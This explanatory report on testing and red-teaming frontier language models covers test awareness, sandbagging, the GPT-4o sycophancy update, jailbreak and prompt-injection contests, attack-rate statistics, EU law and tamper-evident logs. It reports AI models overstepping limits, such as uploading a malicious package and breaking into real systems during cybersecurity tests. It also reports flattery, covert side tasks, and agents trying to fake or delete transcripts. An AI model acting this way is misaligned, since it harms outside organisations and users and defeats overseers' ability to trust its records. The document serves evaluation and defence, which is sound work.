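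In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, measured how much a tight budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) can understate a model's abilities. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and could submit up to 999 answers. Each model made ten attempts at each task, and in five of them it was told whether each answer was correct.

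The gain from a larger token budget varied between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 to five million tokens added 11.9 points. Larger budgets added only about 0.3 points on HealthBench and on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that already allows a large budget. Newer models usually scored higher with large budgets, so a test with a small budget can miss progress between model generations.

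The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed greatly between models. The scoring was also generous, because a problem counted as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, even if the model later gave a different one. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. A bank that has to act on the first answer would see less improvement, but an attacker who can check whether a break-in worked has this kind of feedback.

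The best remedy is to raise the token limit until the score stops rising. When McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking tasks, all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the results were only a lower bound on their ability. Testers can also train the model further for the task. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises to match these efforts to the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers approved of the principle but wanted details, such as how much computing power the developer would use for further training.

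No testing budget will help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. It also reported that the model was among the best it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A test can also be too easy. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough on a test of running influence campaigns to reach the range for one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. The company called the result inconclusive because models had reached the top of the scale and the people they tried to influence were simulated.

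### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently in testing than in use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

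Volkswagen's engineers wrote this software to cheat, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who had ordered it. A language model can learn what tests look like from its training, without anyone writing a test detector, so there may be no single piece of code for an inspector to find. The Volkswagen software was designed both to recognise a test and to behave differently in response. For a language model, evaluators need separate evidence of each, because a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

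The evidence that models can recognise tests is strong. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use to 12 models. They asked each model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real task, and scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model family, the newest model tested did best, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, but it used different transcripts,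 so the figures aren't directly comparable.

These figures show what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them only as an upper bound on how often models consider the question unprompted. The models may also have responded to other cues. In a separate experiment, about 11% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the real-use transcript, and that should have made no difference.

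Some models say, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite system-card figures showing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), omits the full results of a test involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model so often recognised the scenarios. This was reasonable, but it left readers without evidence on what the test was meant to measure.

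There is less evidence that recognising a test changes what models do. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects". Other researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness in several models and found that this changed safety-related behaviour, so test awareness does affect behaviour in at least some models.

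Several remedies can reduce the problem. Evaluators can measure how recognisable each test is and report that beside the result. They can also build tests from real conversations, for instance by replacing the last reply with one from the model under test. However, Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced several messages. Developers can suppress the model's internal signals of test awareness, but the bank can't do this with a vendor's model. It can instead run the system on live complaints while staff make the decisions independently, which is closer to the road test that caught Volkswagen.

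### An update that passed its checks

A test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, even if the name stays the same. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of their interests. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

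OpenAI had tested the same version that it released, but its tests did not measure sycophancy. Users' approval was a poor substitute because people often enjoy flattery. Better version records would not have prevented the failure, but they would have mattered to a company that had evaluated GPT-4o in March and was relying on the result in late April.

A developer can limit such damage by releasing an update to a few users first and keeping the old version ready. If an expert is uneasy about the update, the developer can also delay the release until someone has designed a test for the suspected fault. OpenAI could have shown the new version a set of bad plans and counted how often it praised them.

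### The 2026 cybersecurity-test incidents

The GPT-4o update did well in tests but misbehaved in ordinary use. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which testing itself caused harm, when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of them in July, and a search of about 481 million transcripts later found no others as severe as the four.

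Each evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

Anthropic considered the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, probably scanners that security companies use to check new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation throughout the incident.

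To find out whether the model could have recognised that the system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way during the incident. When researchers replayed part of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but went ahead about as often. It abandoned the upload to the real PyPI only when it was told outright in a message that the target was live, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

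Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target and correctly described it as real, but treated the exercise as permission to attack it. More evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour. A notice that the system was off limits cut the share of replays in which it acted against the company from 69% to 23%, and a firmer operator instruction cut it to zero.

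In the other two incidents, an internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, then repeatedly tried to give up using a command that did not work.

The incidents are strong evidence that a sentence in a prompt cannot replace a barrier. Evaluators should block the connection, check from inside the test that it's blocked, state which systems are in scope, and make sure the model can stop. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation would also have left the models' recklessness undiscovered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

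Volkswagen's cars behaved better when they detected a test, whereas Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a test and behaved worse, which complicates the comparison between them. Anthropic suggests that training on many simulated tasks may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. If so, a realistic test might underestimate the danger from a model that mistakes real life for a test.

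Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. The company built one after the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake, and the test software was designed to provoke the models. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how the models would act in a real network. The difference between the models is more informative because they all faced the same kind of provocation.

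Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic chose between two versions of the model. It had trained one with early forms of exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A difference within a test's noise can still matter in use, so it makes sense to repeat the test before treating two versions as equal.

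The models in all four incidents were running without the safeguards that protect ordinary users. Later checks showed that Anthropic's cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three incidents from July. The incidents are therefore evidence about the models, but much weaker evidence about the complete systems that customers use.

### What a careful evaluator may conclude

Testing is still useful. One confirmed break-in proves that a model can behave that way, and comparing two models on the same test can be more reliable than measuring either one alone, unless one is better at recognising that it is being tested.

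A pass can support a claim that states its own limits. For the complaints system, the bank might write:

> In September 2026, version 4.2 of the system, running on the vendor's model version 2026-09-14, was tested on 400 past complaints that experienced staff considered deserving of compensation, all for claims under $500. It recommended compensation for 376 of them: 352 of the 360 in fluent English and 24 of the 40 in poor English. The bank had not used these complaints to write the prompt or shown them to the vendor before the test. Staff approve every payment. This result is no longer valid if the model, the prompt or the claims limit changes.

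The statement is less impressive than "94% accurate", but a reviewer could check it against the bank's records, and the bank could act on it. Version 4.2 found only 24 of 40 complaints in poor English, so the 95% interval for the share it finds runs from about 45% to 75%, far below the 90% threshold. The evidence supports using version 4.2 for claims in fluent English while staff continue to read the others.

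## Recurring adversarial testing

The 400 complaints in the bank's evaluation all came from customers who deserved compensation. Nobody was trying to trick the system into recommending a payment, so the 94% score doesn't measure how well the system handles fraud. The bank needs an adversarial test to measure that, and the inventory entry for the complaints system links to one dated 20 November 2026.

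An ordinary evaluation estimates how often a system fails on a defined set of cases. Red-teamers look for failures, however rare, and spend their time where the system seems weakest. If they made 2,000 attempts and 40 succeeded, the bank could not conclude that 2% of complaints would fool the system, because most customers don't write like attackers. But a single success would prove the failure is possible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of result an "existence proof" and point out that many red-teamers do not set out to measure anything.

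Other security practices overlap with red-teaming. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a network or software, usually aimed at known kinds of flaw such as a badly configured server. An attacker may not need such a flaw to mislead a language model, because ordinary text can be enough. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses. It can run all year, but the company doesn't control where participants look, and a month without reports may only mean that nobody tried. Monitoring can detect a real attack, but only after it has begun.

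A case from July 2025 shows why an organisation may need to combine these skills. Testers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Either a penetration tester who looked only at the software or a red-teamer who only wrote prompts would probably have missed it.

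### One cycle of testing

A cycle starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. One attacker of the complaints system might be a customer who wants an undeserved payment and can only write the text of a complaint. Another might be a thief who wants other customers' account details. The threat model also has to define a successful attack clearly enough for the testers and the system's owner to agree on the results. A usable definition is "the system recommends compensation for a complaint that two experienced handlers would reject", rather than "the system behaves badly".

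The bank then states in writing which systems the testers may attack, on which dates, and when they must stop, for example if they reach a real customer's records. The bank also needs the vendor's permission, because the language model runs on the vendor's servers. Vague limits are dangerous when the tester is an AI, as Anthropic learned when its models broke into real companies during exercises whose prompts never specified what was in scope.

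The testers' access affects what their results mean. A tester with only the customers' web form works under roughly the same limits as an outside attacker, while one who can read the prompt and switch off protections one at a time will find more weaknesses per hour. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers would have none of these advantages, so a successful attack under these conditions may exaggerate the danger, but a failed one is much stronger evidence of safety than a failed attack through the web form.

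Testers should record every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, along with the system's version and settings. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often cannot correct a misleading success rate afterwards without very detailed data.

The bank next rates the severity of each finding by the harm it could cause and the effort needed to exploit it. A trick that anyone could copy in ten minutes to gain $500 may deserve a faster repair than one that takes an expert a week to gain the same amount. As in an ordinary evaluation, the bank should set the rating criteria before the test.

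A repair can block one attack or remove the weakness behind it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack that got past the company's standard detection methods. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards against the whole class of attack. The bank cannot retrain the vendor's model, but it can make repairs outside it. If testers trick the complaints system into revealing another customer's balance, the surest repair is to stop the system from looking up any account except the complainant's.

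The testers then try the attack again. Many attacks work only some of the time, so one failed retry is weak evidence that the repair worked. If nobody had repaired anything, an attack that used to work half the time would still fail a single retry half the time, but it would fail five in a row only about 3% of the time. Testers should also try variations on the attack, and the bank should rerun its 400 ordinary complaints, since a filter that blocks every attack might also block honest customers.

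Sometimes the retest never happens. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that gets the model to comply with a wide range of forbidden requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The article therefore gives evidence that OpenAI responded to the finding, but not that the repair worked.

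Finally, the team adds each successful attack to a regression suite, a permanent set of tests that it runs on every later version. The suite takes few resources to run and can catch an update that accidentally undoes an earlier fix. OpenAI used such tests to check GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. But a pass shows only that the old attacks no longer work, and a suite becomes less informative as models improve. OpenAI has retired two of its test sets because recent models almost never failed them.

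### Experts, automated attackers and public competitions

Human experts are good at attacks that take several steps or need specialist knowledge, like the one on ChatGPT Agent, but they are scarce and slow. Anthropic found that outside experts who collaborate with it over a long period learn a system well enough to find more complex weaknesses than they would in a single evaluation. It contrasts their work with public bug bounties, which bring in many varied reports.

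Automated attackers can make far more attempts than human experts can, and can repeat them each time a vendor updates its model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four families of automated attack against three Anthropic models. The attacks started from 7,826 harmful goals and produced hundreds of thousands of attempts.

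But an automated attacker may explore only variations on what its designers already know. The nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into parts and recombines them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that for some models a skilled person who learned from the successful attacks could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The gap between people and programs may be narrowing. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

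Competitions attract people with ideas that neither a company's experts nor its software would try, but they depend heavily on a few talented participants. In a large competition held by the security company Gray Swan, researchers identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. Four of those groups each came entirely from one person. With half as many participants, the organiser might easily have missed some of these groups.

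The bank could reasonably run automated attacks on every new version and hire experts before major changes. It is probably too small to hold its own competition, but it can ask whether the vendor has entered its models in one.

### How often to test

A system can become less secure even if nobody changes it, because attackers learn new methods. Testing therefore has to recur at fixed intervals, for example every 90 days. It should also happen between those dates when a change calls for an updated inventory entry, such as a new model version, a new use or permission to use a new tool, or when someone publishes an attack that works on similar systems.

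A short calculation shows what a fixed interval achieves. Suppose that the bank tests every T days, and that a weakness appears at a random moment between two tests. The wait until the next test is T/2 days on average. That test finds the weakness with probability d. If it fails to, the weakness survives for another T days, until a test that again finds it with probability d. On average it takes 1/d tests to find the weakness, so the expected number of failed tests before that is 1/d − 1, or (1 − d)/d. Each of them adds T days:

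Expected exposure = T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

If the bank tests every 90 days and each test has an even chance of finding the weakness, the expected exposure is 45 + 90 = 135 days. Testing every 30 days would reduce it to 15 + 30 = 45 days.

| Interval between tests | Each test finds 20% of weaknesses | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 135 days | 45 days | 18 days |
| 90 days | 405 days | 135 days | 55 days |
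| 365 days | 1,643 days | 548 days | 223 days |

A monthly test that finds 20% of weaknesses leaves the bank exposed for as long as a quarterly test that finds half of them. A manager who replaced the quarterly test with the monthly one could report three times as many tests without making the system any safer.

The formula assumes that weaknesses appear at times unrelated to the testing schedule, that every test has the same chance of finding a given weakness regardless of earlier results, and that repair takes no time. The last assumption is easy to correct by adding the average number of days between discovery and confirmed repair.

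The assumption of equal and independent chances is much less realistic, because testers who use the same tools each quarter will tend to miss the same weaknesses. Suppose that half of all weaknesses are obvious, with d = 0.9, and half are subtle, with d = 0.1. The obvious ones last 55 days on average and the subtle ones 855, so the overall average is 455 days. The formula would give only 135 days, because the average test still finds 50% of new weaknesses. More frequent tests would help, but the bank might gain more by changing the testers or their methods, because a weakness that is subtle to one team may be obvious to another.

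Triggers help because many weaknesses come from changes. If the bank tests each new version before release and that test also has a 50% chance of finding each weakness, half of the weaknesses in new versions never reach customers. If those count as zero days of exposure, the average under the 90-day schedule falls from 135 days to about 68. The bank can arrange these tests for its own changes, but for the vendor's changes it depends on the 30 days' notice in its contract. It gets no notice before a new attack is published.

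### What an attack success rate means

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an attack works on average once in 1,000 independent tries. The chance that it works at least once in 1,000 tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A success rate of 0.1% therefore means little without the attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker can make. A customer who tried this attack in three complaints a year would have about a 0.3% chance of fooling the complaints system. But if 1% of the system's 60,000 complaints a year came from people trying it, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 45%. The bank can reduce this risk by limiting how many complaints each customer files, but it can't stop someone from practising on another product that uses the same language model.

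OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks in an internal test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The earlier figure was 96.23%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. Even so, if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In a separate test with attackers that adapt over a conversation, OpenAI plots results against the number of attempts allowed and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. This is a better way to report robustness. VentureBeat had criticised the company's earlier report on GPT-5.2 for not showing how success rates change with repeated attempts.

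Chouldechova and colleagues asked whether researchers can compare attack success rates. They re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study used the best of 392 responses to each harmful request for its own attack, but generated only one response for the rival. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response among 392 is 98%. The two figures measured different things, so the study could not show which attack was better.

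To test how much repetition alone can achieve, the researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 answers to each request, at a setting that made the answers very random, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack in a published comparison had scored 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because different judges produced the two scores, but it suggests that much of the success of some elaborate attacks comes from repeated attempts.

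Two systems with the same attack success rate on a single try can differ greatly under repeated attack. For example, two systems might each comply 1% of the time across a set of 100 harmful requests. The first has a 1% chance of complying with each request on each try, while the second always complies with one request and never with the other 99. After 392 tries at each request, an attacker would have gotten the first system to comply with about 98 requests and the second with one.

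The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can also distort the comparison. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

(share of real successes the judge detects) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. The distortion is worse when successful attacks are rare. If the true success rate is 0.5% and the judge detects 90% of successes but wrongly flags 1% of failures, the measured rate is about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are actually failures. The Italian researchers guarded against this by counting an attack as successful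 only when at least four of five AI judges agreed. That should remove many random mistakes, but not those the judges share.

Some requests in these tests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten "political" requests in one published set clearly violated OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable, yet a model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe.

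Companies and testers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after the model's release. In sensitive areas such as hacking, Fable 5 automatically passes conversations to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who obtains an alarming answer would therefore need to determine which model wrote it and whether it contains anything dangerous.

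Comparisons between successive versions can be biased toward the newer model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that it built a fixed set of jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. A new model could score higher on such a set simply because it has different weaknesses. To find out whether it is harder to jailbreak, testers have to develop new attacks against it, with the same effort they spent on the old model.

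Testers can instead measure how much it costs to break a system. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. Cost is easier to act on than a percentage because the bank can compare it with what a criminal stands to gain. But the estimates apply only to FAR.AI's toolkit. A more skilled attacker might spend much less, and copying a publicly available jailbreak costs almost nothing.

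### What large programmes have found

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. The testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they stress-tested. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one's protections against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the later one's. The expert could reuse a publicly known weakness on the earlier model but needed a new attack for the later one.

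The fortyfold increase is good evidence that developers can make attacks harder, but it comes from two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found that some other recent models could still be broken by basic, widely available jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks*, by an AISI researcher, describes one model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A buyer who reads that a model "resisted experts for hours" should therefore ask on which subject. The bank should be especially careful if it hosts an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download. AISI found these much harder to protect, because a user can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any filters around it.

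*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent did a legitimate job, such as sorting emails, editing code or operating a website, and the attacker controlled one piece of the material it read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants would not favour a particular company's model.

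After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a rate of 3.2%. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate per submission was therefore 12.8%. Both rates are correct, but comparing this competition's rate per attempt with another's rate per submission would introduce a fourfold error.

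Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with little sign that participants were running out of ideas. A competition that ended a week earlier would have missed many successful attacks, which is a strong argument for repeating such tests.

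Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model could therefore get a perfect score on a regression suite built from attacks on weak models without being tested much. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the same model they had originally worked on, so a single failed retry is poor evidence that a vulnerability has been fixed.

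Participants had some advantages over real attackers, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. But unlike real attackers, they could not adapt an attack over several turns. The organisers had also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have affected their resistance. Several of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were in the competition, although the participation of British and American government testers at least partly offsets their employers' interest. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models.

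A model that resists attackers can still cause harm on its own. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but the same model uploaded a malicious package to a public repository during a test. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but AISI found in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A red team that only imitates hostile users would miss both problems, so the threat model should also include harm that the system causes with no attacker present.

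### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks they find. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

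Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can also fine a company merely for refusing to supply information. Britain's AISI has no such powers.

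The Act gives little detail on how to test, but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to using methods such as red-teaming, setting acceptance criteria in advance, and continuing to evaluate and monitor models after release. They also commit to using independent external evaluators, unless they cannot find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, while Meta declined to sign. Signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary or nothing.

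Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, regulators select important financial firms for threat-led penetration testing. Testers use current intelligence about real attackers to imitate them, and attack the live systems that support the firm's critical functions. A selected firm must do this at least every three years, though its regulator can change the frequency, and must send the authorities a summary of the findings and its plans to fix the weaknesses.

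The AI Act sets no comparable interval and does not require testers to attack live systems. But with three years between tests, the exposure formula would give an average exposure of 1.8 years even if each test found 90% of weaknesses, so these three-yearly exercises cannot replace the more routine annual tests that the same law requires. The two laws also apply to different organisations. The AI Act's testing duty would fall on the vendor of the bank's language model. A European bank that connected the model to its customers' accounts could not rely on the vendor's tests to cover that connection.

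### Whether red-teaming is for show

Critics accuse companies of staging red-team exercises for publicity. They say the company chooses what to test, reports the hours spent, and releases the product regardless of the results. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on the original GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers. Those figures show that OpenAI spent money on testing, but they don't measure whether the testing made GPT-5 safer.

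Some professional testers share part of this concern. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and he and his co-authors draw on that experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They say that companies listen to testers but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables for repair, and do not guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Their bounty programmes for findings about weapons require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements, grade reports against criteria the researchers cannot see, and forbid publication without the company's consent. Such terms can serve the legitimate aim of keeping dangerous methods away from criminals, but they also let a company hide a weakness it has decided not to repair.

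There is good evidence that some red-teaming leads to repairs. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report. From May to August 2025, AISI repeatedly probed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse as OpenAI strengthened them, and the two met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes to the product, policy enforcement and filter training. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. Most of this account comes from OpenAI, although it says AISI also considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

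Testing is useful even if experts eventually break every system, because slowing an attack still has value. An attack that takes an expert seven hours is out of reach for most people, and gives monitoring more time to detect the attempt. However, a company is wrong to treat a red-team exercise as proof that its product is secure.

Whether an exercise is just for show depends largely on what the organisation does with the findings. A reviewer at the bank could pick three findings from the 20 November test and ask for each one's original severity rating, the fix, the version that included the fix, and the retest results. The reviewer should also ask whether any finding has ever delayed or restricted a release. To make it more likely that findings are acted on, the bank could commit in advance to suspending the affected use if a high-severity finding remains open for 30 days, and require someone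 outside the complaints department to approve any exception.

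## What makes a log immutable

A reviewer may want to know when the bank fixed a red-team finding, or which version of the complaints system turned a customer down. To find out, the reviewer has to rely on records that the bank keeps and could rewrite. An "immutable" log is supposed to address that risk, but the term covers three different properties, and each requires the reviewer to trust different people.

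The software for an append-only log has a command for adding entries but none for changing or deleting them. This prevents accidental changes and stops ordinary users from tampering with entries. An administrator who can replace the software or edit the underlying database can still alter them, so readers have to trust everyone with that access.

Write-once storage prevents data from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. Readers of the log have to trust whoever builds and runs the storage. A disc that can physically be written only once is hard to tamper with, but many products enforce the rule in software on ordinary hard disks, where an insider with full privileges and physical access can get around it.

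A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect a change after it has happened. Readers don't have to trust the log's operator, but someone outside the operator's control has to keep an honest record of the log's earlier state and compare it with the current one. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) treat the operator as completely untrusted and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They point out that tampering can't be detected unless someone examines the log.

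Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method that needs little computation and stops someone who takes over a machine from secretly changing the entries it wrote earlier. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, states that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover, because the machine will then record whatever the attacker wants. Cryptography can reveal that entries are missing, but preventing their deletion requires a write-once disc or a paper printout. The bank therefore has reason to use both write-once storage to preserve the log and tamper evidence to let outsiders check it.

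The intruder may also be an AI agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and the investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts.

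### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a very different one, and finding two inputs with the same hash should be impossible in practice.

Storing a hash beside each entry would achieve little, because anyone who edited the entry could also replace its hash. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before it:

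h_i = H(h_{i−1} || i || entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, i is the entry's number, and || means the pieces are joined end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value h_0, such as a row of zeros. The hash of the third entry depends on the first three entries.

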